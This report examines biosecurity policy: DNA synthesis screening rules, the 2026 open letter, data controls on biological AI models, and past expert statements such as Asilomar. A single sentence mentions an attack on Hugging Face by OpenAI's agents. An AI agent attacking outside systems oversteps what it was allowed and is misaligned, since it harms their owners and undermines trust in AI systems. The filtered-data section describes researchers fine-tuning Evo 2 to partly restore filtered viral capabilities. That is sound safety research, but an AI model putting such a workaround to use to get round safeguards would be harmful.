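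The repairs to the screening software went well partly because only a few groups write it, and the researchers could reach them quietly. The repairs didn't address sellers that don't screen or don't install updates. The Hindustan Times article argues that somebody has to pay for regular updates, check that they work and make sure sellers use them. A voluntary system doesn't make anyone responsible for these tasks.

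### A framework, then an order to replace it

The American government used research funding to put pressure on sellers of synthetic DNA without a new law. Gronvall had suggested this in her 2019 interview, arguing that screening would become a commercial advantage instead of a burden if every federally funded scientist had to buy from companies that screen. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI took the same approach. The news service Science|Business, in *US launches new controls to guard against AI*, quoted an official explanation that funding agencies would set screening standards "as a condition of federal funding".

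The White House set out the details in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published in April 2024. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*, the framework expected sellers to screen every order, check any customer who wanted a sequence of concern or a benchtop synthesizer, report suspicious orders, keep records and protect their computer systems. Sellers also had to state, either publicly or to the customer and the funding agency, that they were meeting these requirements.

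That statement was the framework's weak point, because it let sellers vouch for themselves. Sellers could also choose their own screening software, but were supposed to apply standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, where these existed. The framework at first required them to screen each stretch of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). A stricter requirement to screen each stretch of 50 was due to take effect on 13 October 2026.

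The duties for sellers and federally funded buyers started on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, directing officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The order still called for screening, but in a form that the government could verify and enforce, with penalties for scientists and institutions that broke the rules. In July the administration's AI Action Plan repeated the demand and called for enforcement to replace sellers' own assurances.

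Advocates adapted quickly to the new government. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, written for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Weathers (2025) praised Trump's order as a policy that "puts America First" and offered advice on the replacement. But the 90-day deadline passed in early August 2025 with no replacement.

For the next 15 months, sellers had good reason to be unsure which rules applied. ChinaTalk wrote that the administration had "nixed" the old framework and then largely stopped paying attention to biosecurity. But on 2 October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) still treated the 13 October deadline as real. Ram wrote that from that date sellers would have to catch sequences whose function makes them dangerous, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Officials had promised guidance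 on how to do this but had not yet issued it.

Meanwhile, on 29 January 2026, Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Democrat Amy Klobuchar also supports. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers. NIST would run a testing ground for biosecurity tools, and the government would review its existing powers and fill the gaps in them.

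In the House, Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan have a narrower bill. California legislators were considering their own bill, Assembly Bill 1864.

### The open letter of June 2026

On 3–4 June 2026, AI executives, scientists, former officials and DNA makers published an open letter supporting a law to require synthesis screening and recordkeeping. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank, helped organise it. FAI's copy, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), doesn't name the other organisers.

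The signatories asked for four things:

- Sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA, and makers of synthesis machines, should have to check requests for sequences of concern and verify customers before they ship.
- Sellers should have to record orders and sequence data, so that investigators can trace a threat that screening missed.
- Congress should act "this session".
- States should consider requirements of their own, based on existing federal and industry guidelines so that their laws do not conflict.

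This is easier to check than most of the expert statements on AI and biology because it names a legislature, a measure and a date.

The list of signatories is also unusual. It includes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang of Meta. FAI's copy has about 70 names in its main list and nearly 60 more below it. Eight people in the main list work for the DNA makers Twist Bioscience, Ansa and ATUM. One of them, James Diggans, chairs the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and had also signed the AIxBio Global Forum's statement. Other signatories include Eric Horvitz, a leader of Microsoft's protein study, and Gerald Parker, who had run biosecurity at the White House National Security Council.

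The organisers got so many people to agree partly by claiming little about AI. The signatories called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and said that nobody needs a particular view of AI to support screening. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil* who doubts many of the industry's claims, could therefore sign alongside Altman. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* presents the demand as "both pro-AI and pro-safety".

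The request for records is also meant to help investigators, who could search old orders for matching DNA if someone released a pathogen. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel of former American officials and lawmakers, has taken up the wider problem of attribution, or working out who was responsible for an attack. An event summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* warns that AI could design agents that escape existing attribution methods. Order records would still show who bought the DNA, if the attacker bought it from a company that kept them.

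### Whose duty is it?

In the letter, the heads of five AI developers or AI divisions asked Congress to place requirements on DNA sellers, a much smaller industry than their own, and cited the progress of their own products as the reason for urgency. The letter does not ask for limits on AI models. ChinaTalk counts it as an advantage of screening that the burden falls mainly on DNA sellers and only lightly on AI development.

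The best reply to objections to a screening law is that DNA makers want one. Gammack writes that synthetic DNA providers ask the government to regulate them, which companies do not usually do. A law would make competitors that undercut careful sellers by skipping screening pay for it too. Screening works whichever AI model the customer used.

This answers the charge that AI companies are pushing an unwilling industry into regulation, but it doesn't show that screening is enough or that AI developers should have no binding duties themselves. The DNA makers that signed are also not typical, because most of them already screen. A law would therefore cost them little and hurt their cheaper rivals. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the risks of American screening policy.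 That could happen, for example, through a standard that only large companies could afford to meet.

### What the November 2026 rules require

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also called NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026 under Trump's 2025 order. It requires people and organisations that receive federal money for life science, directly or through another institution, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The government is phasing in the rules, which take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy in detail.

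To get certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a system that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test suppliers and screening systems with mock attacks.

The earlier framework covered the sale of benchtop machines, and the new policy also covers their use. A machine must block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns that they cannot resolve.

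The government enforces the rules through federal funding. Compliance now affects whether the government should have paid a grant, so a recipient that falsely claims to comply can face a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A violator can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university, which gives universities a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy.

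### Why experts gave it only measured praise

Three scientists who commented on the policy all wanted more screening, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s report. Two of them had signed the June letter. One, Drew Endy of Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. The other, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was glad that the government had started to act and expected the policy to make misuse harder.

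The main complaint was that the policy leaves out private laboratories, companies and individuals, so it would probably miss a lone attacker, who is unlikely to have a federal grant. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes, because running two systems is inconvenient, but suppliers with only private customers have little reason to screen. According to NTI, the policy encourages screening of all orders but has no mechanism to ensure it.

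Esvelt also found some of the key wording vague, and he worried about the 50-nucleotide minimum because someone might order shorter pieces from several suppliers. Monrad and colleagues share this concern. They write that, because of recent technical advances, gene-length screening is no longer a sufficient safeguard by itself, and that many current systems may need repairs to cope with AI agents. They still call the policy "a big step". Although they have spent years promoting screening, they acknowledge that it could become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority.

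Gronvall pointed to machines already in laboratories. The policy covers new machines but only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks for old ones. She also noted that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering DNA made from scratch, and she wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

NIST has less than a year to write standards, test screening systems and start certifying suppliers. Its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy was not sure the money would come. If NIST falls behind, the government will have to choose between delaying the rules again and leaving scientists with few approved sellers. Esvelt also expected a heavy workload for universities' biosafety officers.

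A later president could also rewrite the policy without Congress. NTI therefore wants legislators to combine the Senate and House bills into one law that covers every supplier, whoever its customers are. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules, and NIST would test screening systems against AI-designed sequences. NTI's support for a law is unsurprising, since it has campaigned for screening for years and its president signed the June letter, but the three scientists described the same gaps in the policy.

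By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers worldwide to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also wants ordinary scientists to be able to buy DNA cheaply and without much trouble. The American policy should help with the testing target, but how much it helps with the screening target depends largely on suppliers that no American funding agency deals with.

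### Britain and the European Union

Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, recommends good practice for sellers and users of synthetic DNA and for makers of synthesis machines, but does not legally require it. It is therefore closer to the 2023 American guidance than to the 2026 American policy.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a law, the Biotech Act, that would require companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesis machines in the EU to screen orders and check that customers have a legitimate need. The requirement would apply regardless of who funded the research. This would close the gap that American experts complain about most, but the European Parliament and the member states must first agree on the text.

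| Rules | Status | Whom they cover |
|---|---|---|
| US framework, 2024 | Replaced in November 2026 | Federally funded buyers and their suppliers, which vouched for themselves |
| US policy, 2026 | Full effect in October 2027 | Federally funded buyers and their suppliers, with checks by NIST |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Before Congress | Gene synthesis providers in general |
| British guidance, 2024 | Voluntary | Sellers, machine makers and users |
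| EU Biotech Act | Proposed in December 2025 | Companies that sell in the EU |

The three approaches could still converge. Hopkins suggests that American rules may spread screening abroad through trade instead of diplomacy, much as the Global Health Security Agenda envisaged in its 2024 statement. She recommends aligning the American rules with ISO standards, which would make this easier. However, the rules would put no trade pressure on foreign companies without American customers, and Gronvall stressed that the policy applies only in the United States.

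### What changed the American rules?

Trump's order of May 2025 best explains the November policy. It told officials to write new screening rules, and it already called for verification, a review at least every four years and the penalties that the policy now contains. The rules look like the next part of a backlog, since officials were also late with their other work on risky biology. A separate policy on high-risk research, dated 20 July 2026, has the same five-year ban and the same exposure to the False Claims Act, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

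Some of the content is older still. The 50-nucleotide length comes from Biden's framework, and the idea of using research funding to reward careful sellers goes back at least to 2019, when Gronvall suggested it. Experts influenced the policy through years of advice to officials, with little publicity.

The June letter fits the timing less well. It came 13 months after the executive order, and its signatories wanted Congress to pass a law covering every DNA synthesis order, whereas the White House issued a policy for grant recipients. Congress had passed neither bill when NTI wrote on 12 November, and NTI hoped for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The letter may have encouraged officials to finish the policy, since it followed five months later and some of the signatories had worked in the White House, but no public document shows that the letter had this effect.

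The industry's wish for equal rules helps explain why nobody fought the policy, but it is too long-standing to explain why the government acted in November 2026. NTI notes that the preamble describes responsible companies having to compete with others that skip safeguards, which sellers had been telling officials for years. But the policy did not give these sellers what they most wanted, because a seller that avoids federally funded customers can still undercut them.

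The influence of worry about new AI models is harder to judge. ChinaTalk sees growing recognition in Washington that the risks of frontier AI may be real, and links it to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and to a ban, since lifted, on Anthropic's Fable model. This could explain why the delay ended when it did, but the October deadline in the old framework explains the timing equally well. Stricter requirements were about to start without the promised guidance. Officials had to either explain the requirements or replace them, and they replaced them three weeks after the deadline.

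Without the letter, the November policy would probably have been much the same, though it might have come later. Any effect of the letter is more likely to appear in the votes on Cotton's bill, which he introduced four months before the letter came out.

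## Who should control pathogen data and biological AI models?

The university laboratories that build most biological AI models rarely restrict who can use them. In early 2026, researchers from American and British institutions proposed instead to control some of the data used to train such models. Most biological data would stay open, but people would have to pass checks to get new data on viruses, and the checks would be stricter for riskier data. In March 2026 this was still only a proposal.

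### Why rules for chatbots don't fit

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey commissioned by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Universities built most of them, although companies are more prominent among the 72 that Epoch AI considers notable. Only 3.8% of the models are available solely through a remote server, the arrangement that lets chatbot companies monitor use and refuse requests. About 58% come with open code for running them, 46% with their training data and 23% with their weights.

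The models are also small. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and even the largest training runs use about a hundredth of the computing power behind the leading chatbots. Nearly all of them therefore fall below the computing thresholds in the EU and Californian laws. President Biden's 2023 order on AI partly addressed this by setting a lower threshold for models that learn mainly from biological sequences, as Peppin (2025) notes, but President Trump rescinded the order.

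Scientists routinely adapt one another's models. About one in five of the models in the survey (253) are further-trained versions of existing ones, and 58 of those build on one family of protein models, ESM-2. A safeguard in the original model therefore has to keep working after further training, which is cheap and common. Epoch AI also observes that progress in the field seems to depend more on good data than on computing power, which is the main argument for controlling data.

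### What protein designers promised

Some of the people who build these models have tried to set their own rules. In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety. The discussions led to *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), a statement dated 8 March. According to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries signed at first, without committing their institutions. A week after the launch, Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) reported 154 signatories from 28 countries. The list had reached 186 by April 2025.

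The signatories include David Baker, who directs the institute and won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and several developers of Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3. No Google DeepMind researchers were among the early signers, according to GeekWire, but two are on the 2025 list.

The signatories made ten promises. The most concrete is to buy DNA only from sellers that can show they follow the industry's standard screening practices. They also promised to assess their software before release, to limit the release of any model with serious risks they could not resolve, and to report worrying research. They kept openness as their starting point because they believed its benefits "strongly outweigh potential risks". Each signatory may decide how to carry out the promises.

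The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* calls the promises on reporting and on buying DNA "obligations", but the organisers had no plans to enforce them, according to GeekWire. Nobody appears to have published a check on compliance. Most of the promises would be hard to check. *Toward Managing AI Bio Risk*, a commentary on the pledge, called it long on general principles and short on concrete actions. The promise on buying DNA is easier to check because a laboratory's purchase records would show whether it had complied. From October 2027, signatories who buy DNA with US federal life-science funding will in effect have to keep that promise.

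The organisers continued the work with a workshop in January 2025, which produced recommended actions for scientists, policy specialists and funders (*Responsible Biodesign Workshop*). When the US government asked for advice on developing chemical and biological models safely, protein designers drew on two meetings and a survey of their community for their reply, according to Rosetta Commons (2025).

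### How many models have safeguards

Epoch AI's surveys give a rough idea of how common safeguards and risk assessments are across the field. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reported that fewer than 3% of more than 360 models had any safeguard. In the newer survey of 1,196 models, the figure was 3.2%, and over half of the models with safeguards were leading LLMs. Among the other models, 1.4% had safeguards, or roughly 17 models. Only 2.5% of all 1,196 models had a documented risk assessment from before their release.

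Assessing a model before release has clearly not become normal practice. The surveys don't show whether the signatories kept their commitments, because they also cover developers who didn't sign and count only what developers documented. The newer survey may also miss some safeguards, because Epoch AI used language models to read most of the papers and checked by hand only the entries where the models had found something.

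Most of these models probably need no safeguard. Nearly half design proteins or small molecules, often for medicine. A small study suggests that developers are no more careful with the riskier models than with the others. In this assessment of 57 leading tools, cited by Chan and colleagues, analysts found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how openly its developers shared it.

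### What happened when builders left viruses out

About a third of the biological models with safeguards rely on filtered training data. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals and plants. The omission weakened the model's predictions about human viruses, as *The time window before biological AI spreads* explains. The developers of ESM3 did something similar with its open version, which also performed worse on viruses.

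Several of the builders had signed the 2024 commitments, which may have influenced them, but the commitments do not specifically ask anyone to leave data out.

Chan and colleagues then trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had excluded, and the model recovered some of the missing ability. They call the recovered ability modest but conclude that filtering training data is not enough by itself. Evo 2's weights are public, so anyone could repeat this training.

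This result supports two conclusions. One is that leaving data out is a weak safeguard for an open model. The other, which the 2026 proposal draws, is that the data gave the model the ability, so restricting the data would make the ability harder to restore. The second conclusion holds only where the data are not already public.

*The time window before biological AI spreads* proposes a third response, which is to govern the period before a model's release. Evaluators would assess both what the model can already do and what it might do with more data. This makes sense for a model that nobody can withdraw after release, but no one currently requires universities to arrange such an evaluation.

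### The Biosecurity Data Levels

The proposal appeared in *Science* in early 2026 as *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. A companion paper by some of the same authors, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out a detailed version. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from them. The name echoes the biosafety levels that laboratories use, but the two scales do not correspond.

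| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access | Examples of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users with managed access | Logs of use, limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range and survival in the environment, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with an accredited identity | Hardware keys, watermarks that help trace leaks |
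| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence, for virus families likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular purpose | Work inside a trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | How variants become more dangerous than natural strains, for virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Users who pass screening in advance | As for BDL-3, with facial recognition and fuller records |

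In a trusted research environment, scientists bring their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. OpenSAFELY, for example, already lets health researchers analyse English patient records this way, without copying them. Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop users from taking out the raw weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. A university could not then publish such a model openly, so the data rules would restrict some models too.

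The levels would apply only to newly created data. Bloomfield and colleagues write that the vast majority of biological data would fall under BDL-0, but they don't give a percentage. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes the protected part as "a narrow band". That description fits the upper levels better than BDL-1, which could cover new sequences from any virus that infects an animal, plant or fungus. A large part of new virology data might therefore need at least managed access.

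Researchers have endorsed the principle of data controls, but it is unknown how many of them would back these five levels. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a framework. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, they endorsed data controls against harmful uses such as bioweapons, at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) trace the proposal to that conference in *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare.

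### A rabbit virus at four levels

An invented disease, hutch fever, shows how the levels would work. A veterinary college studies this mild viral illness of pet rabbits. The virus has never infected a person, but it belongs to a family that can cause pandemics in animals and includes some viruses that infect people.

Suppose a college studies a virus in rabbits and classifies its data by Biosecurity Data Level (BDL). The rabbits' weights and temperatures are BDL-0, so the college can post them online. The virus's genome is BDL-1, so a scientist elsewhere would need managed access, and the database would log her downloads. Results showing whether the virus infects hares are BDL-2, and she would have to prove her identity to see them. Measurements of how quickly each variant spreads between hutches are BDL-3. To use those, she would need approval for her specific study and would have to run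 it inside a trusted research environment. None of the data are BDL-4, because this virus's family is not likely to cause a human pandemic.

The level depends on the virus's family and on what the scientists measure, so a harmless virus can face strict controls because it is related to dangerous ones. Scientists would also classify a project before collecting data, but BDL-4 includes data on variants "demonstrated to enhance" a dangerous trait, and they can't know whether a variant does that until they have results.

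### Who would decide

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would specify which virus families, measurements and quantities of data belong at each level. The scientist in charge of a project would classify it first, and a local or regional committee would review the decision within a guaranteed time. The board itself would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

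The design is meant to address complaints about the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which both funds American research and oversees much of it. Its committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and scientists have found some decisions arbitrary and hard to appeal. Its biosafety guidelines also bind only institutions that accept its grants, whereas the new rules would bind everyone, including companies.

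Bloomfield and colleagues criticise American policies on dual-use research for making scientists judge what is "reasonably anticipated" to happen, but their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 require a similar judgement about what an AI system is "reasonably anticipated" to learn from the data. They acknowledge that much work remains before scientists could apply the levels objectively.

### The case against restricting data

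Critics warn that restrictions could slow science and international collaboration, according to *Responsible AI in biotechnology*. The WHO considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that governments should lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. Officials would have to do this within days for it to be useful, and they could not reverse it, because nobody can recall data from the open web. Permanent release may still be acceptable during an outbreak, when vaccine developers need the data most.

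Controlled access need not stop research. The UK Biobank gives scientists worldwide access to genetic and health data on 500,000 people under a single set of rules, and they have used it to publish over 18,000 papers (Judd, 2026). But the Biobank is one well-funded collection, and virologists who compare genomes from many databases might have to apply to each one.

Much of the worrying data is already public. Judd points out that the American programme for the most dangerous pathogens controls who may possess them but not who may read their genetic sequences, many of which are in the public database GenBank. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this and propose restricting only new data. They expect the greatest danger to come from functional data, which record what a virus does as well as its sequence. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* also describes the shortage of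 functional data as a current barrier to more capable models. Producing these data takes expensive laboratory work, so restricting them could delay such models. The argument is much weaker for BDL-1, because large collections of ordinary viral sequences are already public.

Some experts doubt that withholding pathogen data would limit models much, since design methods often rely on unrelated or easily available data. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, citing the phage work as an example. If models can learn enough this way, the levels would need revision. Bloomfield and colleagues ask researchers to test this by training the same model with and without a particular kind of data. The order of the levels is a reasonable guess until those tests are done.

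Researchers in poorer countries may have the most to lose from data controls. The *Science* paper recommended designing the controls so that they do not exclude these researchers, according to The Times Kuwait's *Over 100 biologists call for tighter controls on infectious disease data*. Under the companion plan, Congress would pay for a secure platform that small laboratories could use, and usage fees could help cover its running costs. The plan does not specify who would pay those fees for a laboratory in a country such as Malawi. A country that sent virus samples to an American laboratory might also need American permission to study the resulting data.

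The rules would also need to be similar everywhere, because open data cross borders freely. According to the description of the podcast *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, the United States generates most of the high-tier data. If so, an American rule on data would cover more of the problem than an American rule on DNA sellers does.

A different approach is to control the tools. Under a plan NTI published in January 2026, access to a biological AI tool would depend on how risky the tool is (*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, 2026). This can work only for tools that stay on their developers' servers. Governments could combine it with data controls, which apply before anyone trains a model.

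### How governments, funders and databases have responded

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the National Academies to study the security implications of training AI models on biological data that the government hosts, funds or owns (*Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*). The resulting report treated data as the leading indicator of new AI capabilities, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of one of its chapters. The report also found that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

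American policy has since focused on making more data available for AI. In late 2025 the White House announced the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy and the national laboratories will build an AI platform for federal scientific datasets. Axios contrasts this "move fast" agenda with the call for data controls.

The two could be compatible, because a government platform can hold data without publishing them. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* notes that the national laboratories can host AI training on classified or sensitive data. This is close to what the upper levels would require, although it was unclear whether the Genesis Mission would prioritise biodefence.

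Funders have also mostly paid for more and better data. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* cites the Department of Energy's genome and microbiome programmes and a knowledge base on possible future epidemics from the vaccine funder CEPI. IBBIS's handling of the sensitive files from Microsoft's protein study shows that tiered access can work on a small scale, though doing this for a large public database would be far harder.

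Neither the Genesis Mission nor these data programmes adopt the Biosecurity Data Levels. Two of the researchers who proposed the levels were still calling for a mandatory federal system when they spoke to Lawfare in March 2026, and it is unclear whether any government, funder or database has adopted the levels since. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the NIH or similar bodies abroad could set their own rules first if Congress does not act quickly. The NIH could do this through its grant conditions, but, like the November policy on DNA orders, these would not cover privately funded companies, which could still publish the same data.

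## Do expert statements change what governments and companies do?

Expert statements have sometimes changed policy, mostly when the signatories controlled the work or a funder could enforce what they asked for. In February 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions for combining DNA from different organisms, and the US government issued guidelines 16 months later. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months, but no leading developer did. The Biosecurity Data Levels are still only a proposal and may or may not change policy.

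### Five ways a statement could work

An expert statement can put an issue on the agenda, so that officials start discussing something they had ignored, and a study, a hearing or a budget follows. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) describes how experts on trade in services persuaded governments to include services in world trade negotiations. Governments had not previously talked about services as a kind of trade. It is hard to show that any one statement put an issue on the agenda, because the event that alarmed the experts has usually alarmed officials too.

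Expert statements can also establish shared terms. They have succeeded in this when the same categories later appear in laws, test reports and company policies, including those of people who disagree about what to do. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits American arms control experts with a key role in spreading such ideas internationally. Those ideas helped produce the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

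When experts from rival countries sign the same text, officials find it harder to claim that the other side would never accept it. This should lead negotiators to cite the text, or a government to drop an objection. Delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention do cite the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, but they still argue over whether to endorse them.

Experts may supply wording that officials can use. This is the easiest effect to check, because anyone with the successive drafts can see when a phrase first appeared and where it came from. Research summarised by Cross found that legislators sometimes vote on rules that international policy networks have already written in full.

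Finally, a public promise can make signatories answerable for their own conduct. If it works, they behave differently from similar people who did not sign, especially when the promise becomes hard to keep. Somebody has to check whether they do, and nobody appears to have done so for the promises protein designers made in 2024.

Most of these texts are soft law, meaning guidelines, standards and pledges that shape conduct without legal force. Companies can ignore soft law, but it becomes stronger when ignoring it has consequences. For example, a funder can make a guideline a condition of its grants, or a regulator can refuse to approve products from companies that did not follow it.

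### When officials listen to experts

The best-known theory of expert influence comes from the political scientist Peter Haas, who edited a 1992 special issue of *International Organization* on what he called epistemic communities. In the issue's introduction, Haas (1992) defines these as networks of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim.

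In Haas's account, officials turn to such a network when they are uncertain, often after a crisis or a failed policy. The experts explain how the problem works, which changes what officials think their country's interests are. The influence lasts if the experts then get positions in ministries, advisory bodies and international secretariats.

By this definition, a list of signatories is usually not an epistemic community. The people who signed the June 2026 letter on DNA synthesis agreed on a measure but disagreed about how dangerous AI is. Their agreement despite this difference made the list impressive, but they could not have given a minister consistent advice on what to do next.

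Later studies, which Cross brings together in a table, suggest that experts are more persuasive when they can reach the top decision makers, get involved while the terms of the debate are still open, and face less united rivals. It also helps to have respected numerical data and a proposal that fits what institutions already do. AI-enabled biological risk meets some of these conditions. Officials are uncertain and the debate is young, but the data on uplift are weak and AI companies also have access to ministers.

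Critics think this research exaggerates the power of experts. According to Cross, David Toke and Ronald Krebs object that scholars take experts' access to officials for granted and overlook more persuasive competitors. Krebs also asks whether experts are really pursuing their own careers or their countries' interests. Others argue that experts bargain like everyone else in politics, so their knowledge doesn't decide the outcome.

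Cross replies that influence is a matter of degree. She expects networks whose members know and trust one another to have more influence, and suggests testing this by comparing cases. She would count even a small effect as significant when the change is highly controversial. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a scholar who looks hard enough can nearly always find a small effect. Haas himself accepted that the distribution of power between states limits what experts can achieve. One contributor to his special issue found that agreement among experts mattered only in areas removed from the main political fights.

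### Asilomar and the rules on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. The virus could make human cells in a dish cancerous. Microbiologists urged him to stop, and he called off the experiments in early 1972. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) explains that many people entering the field were biochemists who had never learned to handle infectious organisms.

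By June 1973 scientists had found easier ways to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different species. The organisers of a conference that month set aside half an hour to discuss the hazards. The participants then asked the National Academies for an expert panel, and the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to chair it. In July 1974 he and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most dangerous kinds of experiment. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and call an international conference.

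The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped develop the technique, so they were giving up work of their own. One company that sold the necessary enzymes enclosed a notice with a shipment, telling the buyer not to use them for the experiments described in the letter.

The conference met at Asilomar in February 1975 with 133 molecular biologists, 50 of them from outside the United States, along with 16 journalists and four lawyers. Participants agreed that some experiments were hazardous but disagreed about which ones. Some feared that the pause would become a permanent ban, while others feared that governments would ban the research if scientists looked careless. Berg later recalled that the debate changed direction when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting precautions to match.

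*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out precautions for four levels of risk, ranging from laboratory coats and a ban on food in the room to airlocks, showers and treated exhaust air. It also recommended using bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and it listed experiments that nobody should do yet, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The precautions were to be stricter at first and change as scientists learned more.

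Many scientists thought the NIH committee's first complete draft of the guidelines, in the summer of 1975, was weaker than what had been agreed at Asilomar. Berg and others objected, 48 biologists signed a protest, and the press reported the dispute. The committee tightened the text in December, and the NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976.

The NIH guidelines were soft law, but funding conditions, market access and a city ordinance gave them a force close to that of ordinary law. On their own, they bound only the NIH's staff and the people it funded. The health secretary later told the Food and Drug Administration to approve products made with recombinant DNA only if the developers had followed the guidelines. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance with extra requirements.

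The evidence that the scientists made a difference is unusually good. The NIH did what the 1974 letter asked, its guidelines developed from the Asilomar text, and a public protest reversed an attempt to weaken them. The government might well have acted anyway, since the public was worried, but probably later or through different rules. Several bills failed in Congress, partly because scientists lobbied to keep oversight with the NIH, so the scientists also helped prevent a law that some of their critics wanted.

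The British response helps to separate the letter's effect from the conference's. After the letter came out, the Medical Research Council essentially banned the listed experiments, and a working party reported to Parliament in January 1975, a month before the Asilomar conference. Both steps came too early to be results of the conference. The letter can explain them, though a 1973 smallpox leak from a London laboratory, which killed two people, had already made the British public nervous.

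### The warning against mirror life

A mirror bacterium would have left-handed DNA and right-handed proteins, the reverse of natural life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that such an organism might escape both immune systems and the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check. They published the warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report.

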